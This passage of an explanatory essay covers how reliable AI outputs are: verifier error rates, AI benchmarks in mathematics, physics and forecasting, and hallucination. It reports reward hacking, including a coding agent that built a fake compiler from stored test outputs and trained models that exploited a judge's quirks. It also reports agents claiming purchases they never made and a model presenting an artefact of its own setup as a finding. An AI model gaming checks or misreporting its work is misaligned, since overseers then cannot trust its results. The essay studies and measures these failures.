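independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, had 21 judge configurations with ρ = 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrives at 2.2 votes for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong verdict less than once. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amounted to 3.5, even when all ten agreed.

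### When a system learns to pass the check

The formula treats *f* as fixed, which is reasonable if the verifier's weaknesses don't influence the attempts. But when developers train a model on a verifier's rewards, or run a search that keeps whatever scores best, wrong answers that the verifier accepts become more common and the false acceptance rate rises. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system satisfies the check but misses the goal, which doesn't require anything like an intention to cheat.

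How much harm a verifier's errors do in training depends more on their kind than on their number, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. If the verifier makes mistakes at random, right answers still earn more than wrong ones, by τ − *f* on average. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model they were training, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. (Not every model is so robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.)

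Errors that a model can trigger are far worse. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and only 0.6% of the trained model's answers were right, instead of 85.6%. In a separate case, an AI judge tended to approve answers that began as if reasoning would follow. A model trained against that judge produced just the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

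In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with another AI model marking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers as a reference. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two markers, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. The researchers also checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as newly met during training. On medical questions, all three panel models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

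The model's score on an outside medical benchmark also peaked, at training step 200, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score the marker gave it kept rising. The marker made mundane mistakes, such as giving credit for two required points when the answer made only one.

Search can have this effect without any training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but not tests that combined the same features as a real user would. The researchers measured how much higher the agents scored on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

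In one task, an agent had to write a compiler. During the search it wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line program that didn't compile anything but used a table of stored outputs, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler in favour of this program because it had the higher visible score.

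Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature of, for example, a database. The code passed every visible test but failed when a query used two features together. The gap therefore shows how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason. It was wider on bigger tasks. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Longer searches didn't reliably close it. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none of the models tested, all from early 2026 or before, had a gap of zero.

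Developers can't detect any of this from the reward, because a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what developers observe during such training is in general not enough to identify the errors the verifier accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) could measure the effect of such errors because they built a task in which a program computes the true quality of every attempt. They trained models on deliberately weakened verifiers, including one that rewarded padding. The score that verifier gave rose to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

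### Error rates for agents that use computers

Some AI agents operate a web browser to book tables or buy things. Checking whether they succeeded is hard, because the evidence may be one screenshot among dozens, and an agent may report a purchase that it never made. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used AI verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their new Universal Verifier. They tested the verifiers against human labels, using 140 attempts labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

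The last column gives the precision ceiling at these rates for a task where an agent succeeds one time in ten. Each cell gives the figure for the in-house set first.

| Verifier (and the model it runs on) | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Ceiling at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 16% / 14% |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 38% / 25% |
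| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 25% / 20% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 41% / 23% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 88% / 49% |

When the older verifiers ran on a newer model, they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier did better on the same model because of its design. It writes a list of success criteria before seeing the attempt, searches all the screenshots for the best evidence on each criterion, and checks separately for side effects nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

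The 8% is a fairer estimate than the 1%, because the researchers developed their verifier by testing it on the in-house set, and 1% of the failures in a set that small is at most about one case. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, and the Universal Verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

These error rates affect published results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 completed 90.6% of the tasks as judged by the benchmark's own verifier, and 71.0% as judged by the Universal Verifier.

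### Better checks

Adding tests can catch errors that the original tests miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 19 to 29%. But the added tests can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, according to the survey, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones proved wrong on inspection. More tests also don't always stop reward hacking. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25. The extra tests seem to help mainly when an agent could do the work but lacked the information.

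Since people can't write tests for everything, AI models increasingly write them too. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, then tested the verifiers on solutions known to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79 to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67% of right solutions and about 5% of wrong ones. On a problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt, those average rates would limit the success rate from retrying to 11%.

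A useless verifier can also have a low false acceptance rate, because one that rejects every solution never accepts a wrong one. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed closely, around nine in ten wrongful rejections came from verifiers of this kind. Running the verifier on one correct solution would have exposed the fault, but many of the AI agents never ran that test. Human-made verifiers have defects too. The researchers had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own verifiers were faulty, including 35 where a program counted skipped tests as passed.

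A better AI marker also helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger marker, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow during training. But the stronger marker could apply only the criteria on its list. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred those from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and more long-winded.

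Combining verifiers helps more when they make different mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members, even though it was worth only 2.6 independent votes. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Different kinds of verifiers, such as a test suite and a human reader, may share fewer errors than two AI models.

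Another approach is to let the verifier investigate. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that opens the files an agent has produced, examines the state of the software, and revises its own checking procedure as it goes. On 600 office tasks, a single attempt succeeded 22.3% of the time. Picking the best of six attempts with an ordinary evaluator raised this to 31.2%, and the new method reached 37.0%. A system with access to the benchmark's real scores while it worked reached 42.6%. Part of the gain came from recognising successes that the agent had already produced.

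Held-out checks address reward hacking more directly, because a system can't adapt to tests that never influence its training or its search. Zhao and colleagues used such tests to expose the fake compiler. But if developers keep choosing the version with the best hidden score, the hidden tests become part of what the system is optimized for, and the protection is lost. Checking a sample of answers by other means can also correct a training run. In experiments by Moya and colleagues, such audits reduced the number of wrong answers accepted and increased the number of right answers. Arunkumar and colleagues audited the verifiers before training and, with a short trial run, could predict which kind of failure each would cause.

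When no available check is good enough, a system can decline to answer, but it will also discard some correct answers. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired real software issues and an AI verifier that filtered its repairs. With one attempt per issue, the filter cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw out good repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

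That calculation assumes a wrong repair is no worse than no repair. Where wrong answers do harm, the precision ceiling helps determine when to abstain. If an accepted answer has a 17% chance of being right, it is worth submitting only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one.

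## How reliable are AI-generated claims that nobody has checked?

Researchers can't tell how often unchecked claims are right without checking some, so they test AI systems on questions whose answers are known to them but not available to the system. The system submits one answer, which they grade afterwards. The share of right answers estimates how far to trust the same system's unchecked answers to similar questions. In tests of this kind in October 2026, that share ranged from zero to 98%.

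### Internal checking and external feedback

A system that gets one submission may check its work many times before handing it in. It can write a proof, have a second AI model look for gaps, and start again if the second model finds one. This is *internal checking*, because every verdict comes from within the system. *External feedback* depends on the ground truth, as when a referee who knows the answer rejects a proof and lets the author try again. A test with one submission rules out external feedback but allows as much internal checking as the system's designers choose to run.

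Running code is a partial check on AI-generated claims. A program's output doesn't depend on the answer a model predicted, so a numerical calculation can expose a wrong formula, but it can't show that the model misread the question. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents posted studies to a shared server, where anyone could check the results by running the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Agents can apparently catch some of their own mistakes under these conditions, but the number of corrections doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

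### Ten unpublished proofs

First Proof (2026), a non-profit run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems in October 2026. Mathematicians had already solved each problem with a proof of at most 12 pages but hadn't made the proof public. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. About thirty expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. For the first time, wrong answers lost marks, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a bad proof.

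First Proof tested GPT-6 Astra directly. The other four entrants were *harnesses*, software that breaks a problem into steps and calls one or more models many times. One harness, Humanize, used an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

| System | What it runs on | Correct proofs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | A harness that calls GPT-6 Astra and several other models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
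| Humanize | A harness that calls the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

A claim can be reliable even if nobody else has checked it. Dismissing GPT-6 Astra's proofs because they were unverified would have meant discarding seven correct ones, which cost less than $4 per attempt.

Kimi K3's proofs were also unverified, and every one contained major errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated in May that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. The referees found Kimi K3, an open-weight model, generally weaker than the best model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind on research mathematics. So good scores on public benchmarks don't guarantee that a model's proofs are equally reliable.

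ProofCouncil's two extra proofs cost about $1,850. In First Proof's previous round, in June, an earlier version of the harness came first with six or seven correct answers (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). When its main model got stuck, it could consult a "council" of models from other companies. Internal checking may well explain the lead in October too, but ProofCouncil also had more models and made more attempts, and a lead of two problems out of ten could be luck. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

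Correct proofs can also be hard to use. The referees judged that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions cited earlier work adequately, and they gave about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative marks for writing quality. Both faults make a proof slower to check, because a reader has to work out which steps are new and which rest on known results.

### Fifty physics calculations

A larger test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), gave an even better result. It collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many were made by changing a published calculation, for example by moving it from five-dimensional spacetime to four, so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. The problems asked for specific numbers instead of formulas, which made grading simple and guessing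 almost useless.

Five AI agents attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without. They could write and run their own programs both times.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra got 49 answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Web search is outside help but not feedback, because these answers weren't online. It also made little difference, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little.

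GPT-6 Astra's score was initially lower because the researchers had marked it wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with GPT-6 Astra's. Part of the answer key had been unverified human solutions, worked out in private notes or adapted from old code.

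This procedure could in principle overstate the model's accuracy. Answers were rechecked only when the expert and the model disagreed, so an error they shared would have gone unnoticed. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the calculations weren't always independent. Faulty answer keys are common enough in this field that *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts regraded several leading physics benchmarks, has "Broken Evaluations" in its subtitle.

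The remaining mistakes varied with the agent's strength. Some of the weaker agents' errors, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, would have been obvious to an expert. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. On one problem, it took the starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and got no feedback, so the error carried through the rest. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two solvable problems as impossible, which shows that a model's claim that something can't be done also needs checking.

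A correct number alone also doesn't show that the analytical argument behind it is valid. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI systems to derive published results and extend them to new conditions, rests on this premise. When the answer to a calculation can't be guessed, a correct number is good evidence that the method was sound, but weaker evidence that the same method will work in a different case.

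### Problems that nobody has solved

Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. First Proof's problems were harder, but somebody had already found a short proof for each. Every question in both sets is therefore certain to have an answer that isn't too long. People often want to use AI on questions without that guarantee.

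In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried its Gemini model on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The system attempted 700 problems that an online database listed as open, and an AI verifier narrowed the results to 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians then reviewed them and reached a clear verdict on 200:

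| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only on a reading that missed the point of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The 13 survivors included 8 problems whose solutions were already in the literature. That left 5 that seemed to be new.

All 200 had already passed an internal check. The rate was low partly because open problems are hard, which lowers the highest achievable precision. The fifty proofs in the second row of the table failed differently. They were valid but answered a trivial version of the question. Checking the steps would not have exposed this, because recognizing it required knowing what Erdős meant.

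Those figures are out of date, because AI agents have since solved problems as important as the Navier–Stokes problem, which had a million-dollar prize. But the experiment still shows why we shouldn't expect a success rate on solved problems to hold for open ones. If GPT-6 Astra proves 70% of theorems that have 12-page proofs, its success rate could be far lower on conjectures that might be false or might need 500-page proofs.

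### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system that can do a physicist's day of work is also reliable on easy questions. It uses 544 questions that most people find simple, grouped in families of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

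The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had four tries and needed only one success, they scored 100%. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. So they could solve every problem family, but not reliably. Retries would fix nearly all of these failures if a verifier checked the answers, but a person who asks once and can't check the answer gets no benefit from the 100% score.

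Small error rates also add up. If a job needs twenty correct answers in a row, each answer is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole job comes out right only 54% of the time.

Each original question was included only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong within four tries, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. The AI commentator Ethan Mollick, discussing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, writes that the gaps in the newest models are no longer about simple errors (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). That may be largely true of text, but Kelly and colleagues' results make it doubtful for pictures.

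Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise, in which a person is skilled at some professional tasks but not others, seems to apply to machines as well, since a model's record on physics is a poor guide to how well it counts mugs.

### Work that has no answer key

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the first round, in October, used six models and 11 tasks. People graded each result against a list of what Epoch expects from an employee, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely give the task to a model.

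*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch tested newer models the next month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra remained at 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

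In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a claim that needed a checker. It ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the 22% was accurate but reflected the output limit rather than the models' abilities.

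"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, leaving only those they haven't. It had dropped a basic chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. The standard is also strict. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. Still, scores of 65% and 82% point to more than an occasional slip.

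### Does training explain the difference?

Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. This may be because AI learns best where answers are easy to check, an idea known as verifier's law. Developers can reward a model for the right number many times a day, but they have no quick and reliable way to reward it for noticing which result matters. If they use another AI to mark the model's judgement, the model may learn how to get high marks from that AI rather than how to judge well.

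The physicists' experience fits this account. Chandra and colleagues write that agents lack a researcher's "taste" in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard. They add that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different ones.

Owen and Bye (2026) give a more measurable example in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The simplest version of the training explanation does not easily account for this result, because the agents had feedback and retries: they could measure how well each idea worked, yet still fell far short. They seem to have lacked good ideas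 to test.

Models evidently don't answer questions reliably just because the answers are easy to check. A program could instantly mark answers to the mug-counting questions, yet the best models' mistakes cluster on visual questions like these. Perhaps developers haven't trained models much on such pictures, or perhaps the way models process images loses the detail they need, in which case more rewards in training might not help.

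Other explanations don't involve training on checkable tasks. Employees know things about their organisation that nobody has written down, and a model without that knowledge will do worse however it was trained. Missing information can't be the full explanation, because Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. Open-ended work may also be harder in general, for people as well as models. And the two kinds of test measure different things, since a physics answer has to match one number while an article has to meet many requirements.

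These explanations could all be true, and comparing finished models can't distinguish between them. A better test would be something like training two copies of one model with equal effort, one on a checkable version of some work and the other on a less checkable version. For now, the training explanation is plausible as an account of the broad pattern, but it is far from established.

### Why models state guesses as facts

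Unreliable answers would do less harm if models indicated which ones were guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they often don't. It traces *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements from a language model, to two causes.

The first source of error is the early stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Grammar follows patterns that the model can learn, but people's birthdays are arbitrary, so the model has little chance of learning one that appears only once in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

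The second cause is grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

while "I don't know" scores 0:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
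|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance in every row. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to set a penalty like this and state the threshold in the instructions. Brier raised the same concern about scoring weather forecasters in 1950. Training can also encourage guessing if a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, because admitting ignorance then scores no higher than a wrong guess.

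Which of two models scores better can depend on the grading rule. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini got 24% of a set of short factual questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model scored higher on the share of all questions answered correctly, but when the models gave an answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right nearly half the time, compared with about a quarter for o4-mini.

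First Proof used negative marks to discourage systems from submitting proofs that were likely to be wrong, and one entrant, Anthropic's harness Siege, did leave some problems unanswered. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten proofs, three of which were wrong. This wasn't necessarily overconfident, because if a wrong proof loses as many marks as a right one gains, a system that is right 70% of the time should always submit. That reasoning doesn't justify the Kimi K3 system's submissions, since it also submitted ten proofs and none was right. A system's decision to submit a proof was therefore almost no evidence that the proof was right.

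Models don't seem to judge their own work well on open-ended tasks either. In Epoch's November round, they preferred their own output to better work by people. Owen and Bye subtitled their article on automating AI research "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

A model can attach a confidence level to its answer, such as 90%, but that number is also an unverified claim. It becomes informative once somebody has measured how often the model's answers to similar questions are correct at each confidence level. That measurement applies only to the model and type of question tested, and developers now replace models every few months.

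The errors are also getting harder to see, so readers who used to spot unreliable answers by their crude mistakes are losing that cue. An expert would immediately notice a formula for the wrong number of dimensions, but might well miss a wrong statement about how fast a series converges, which was one of Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes.

### Too few people to check

First Proof's review brought in thirty experts for two days to grade at most fifty proofs, or more than a day of expert time per proof. GPT-6 Astra's proofs cost $3.60 each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", and the graders in June were paid. Ordinary peer review of a mathematical proof usually takes six months or more.

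In November 2026, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 conference, about twice as many as for recent editions. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the committee's new experimental rules, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Every submission is public, names its authors, and must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

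None of these rules shows that a proof is correct. The public list puts the authors' reputations at risk, which gives them a reason to check their own work first. The video tests whether at least one person understands the paper, and a reviewer can watch it in far less time than it takes to read the proof. Someone who understands a proof has probably checked much of it, but people also understand proofs that turn out to be wrong. The limit of five evidently didn't keep the total down.

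The economist Christian Catalini and his colleagues expect the same shortage across the economy. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* summarises their argument that AI makes work cheap to produce, while judging it remains expensive. In their account, companies will be tempted to use AI to check AI's work, which fails when both systems make the same mistakes, or to skip checking because their competitors do.

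The number of human checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it and finding out where they went wrong, and Catalini warns that AI is taking over the junior jobs where they used to learn this way. In an early example from physics, some of Chandra and colleagues' problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the techniques and get an original result. An AI agent now produces the result for a few dollars, and Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors should set such problems only if everyone understands that the point is to work through them.

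## How well do AI systems forecast when events score them?

First Proof needed thirty experts to grade at most fifty proofs. Election forecasts don't need graders, because the result can be used to score every human and AI forecast at once with almost no effort. AI systems can therefore build up long public forecasting records, and several organisations have kept such records since 2024.

Future events also make a harder test than most benchmarks. A model may have read the answer to an old question during training, and the answer key may be wrong, as the physicists discovered. When someone asks in June who will win an election in November, no training text or answer key contains the result. (Some questions are near-exceptions. Britain's second-quarter economic growth was already determined on 1 July 2026, but the statistics office wasn't due to publish its first estimate until 13 August.)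 An AI system can still look up other people's predictions, so a good score may reflect skill at finding good forecasts as well as making them.

### ForecastBench

The claim that AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters rests largely on *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing contest for AI systems, and the only such contest that compares them with superforecasters. Half of the design, the *dataset questions*, suits machines particularly well. A program generates these questions from templates and regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The *market questions* come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens,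 so the price serves as a rough probability.

A new system appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days. A preliminary leaderboard lists it once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Developers may give their models search tools, extra training or any other help. The leading system in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

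*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in an earlier round. It mentioned two guesses about when AI would catch up. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Cowen's guess now looks much better, because by July 2026 the institute could no longer distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from that of systems by Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind.

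The *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for evidence of a difference. But a test with too little data can miss a real difference, and a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a value of 0.14. The institute's word "likely" is therefore appropriate, and more so for Cassi than for the others.

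Cassi's system also ranked ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers and working out how often something has happened, which computers do easily, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on them by May. (Most entrants do worse on market questions than the market price they were shown.)

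### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, describes the baseline as a snapshot from July 2024 of individuals working largely alone and hardly updating their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the Good Judgment Project's own experiments showed that teams did better than individuals. The company thinks a fair contest would let them do both. It also complains that some of the "market" questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that decision-makers rarely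 need answers to such questions.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a client who believed the parity result might buy cheaper forecasts from a machine. The objection about the old baseline doesn't depend on trusting the company, because the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters remain ahead is weaker. The company says it hasn't found AI models to be their equal in its client work, but adds that the sample is small.

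It also cites the US central bank's interest rate cut in September 2025. Beforehand, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. If the market's estimate was 92%, its Brier penalty was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. Anyone who habitually claims certainty would have scored as well as the superforecasters on that question.

The company has published newer human scores, from a comparison that included no AI system. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These figures assumed that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call. If she lost, both scores would be worse and the gap wider. About three-quarters of the lead came from Iowa, Ohio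 and Michigan, where the superforecasters had been more confident than the market in the Democrats who won. That may have been good judgement in three separate races, or one correct view about the national mood.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new types of question, but seems not to have reported results yet. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. He had recently talked to people at the institute, but still linked to the July results for ForecastBench.

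### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus recruits human forecasters each season, which avoids comparing AI systems with an old baseline. It chooses ten professionals, or "Pros", for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Developers enter AI forecasting programs, or bots. The ten bots that do best on questions the Pros don't answer become the bot team, so a bot can't qualify through a lucky run on the questions that decide the match.

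In spring 2026 the two teams met on 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each one and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Good Judgment's superforecasters mostly couldn't do on ForecastBench. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus took the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions and compared the two. If the event happened, the bots' score was

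100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability).

For example, if the bots gave 60% to what happened and the Pros gave 75%, the bots scored −22. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for six seasons. The last column converts it into the probability the bots typically gave to what happened, as a share of the Pros' probability.

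| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Bots' probability relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 99.7% |

For a year the bots showed no sign of catching up. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, they closed nearly the whole gap with professionals. Luck is unlikely to explain the change, because the ranges for those two seasons are far apart. Wilson's earlier *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring result in September. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as showing that its professionals led "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in the latest seasons.

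The summer difference of 0.26 points has a *p*-value of 0.935, so the data give almost no reason to think that either team was better. They also don't prove that the teams were equal, because the range in the table, calculated approximately from the *p*-value, includes leads of several points for either team.

The best individual people still outscored the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

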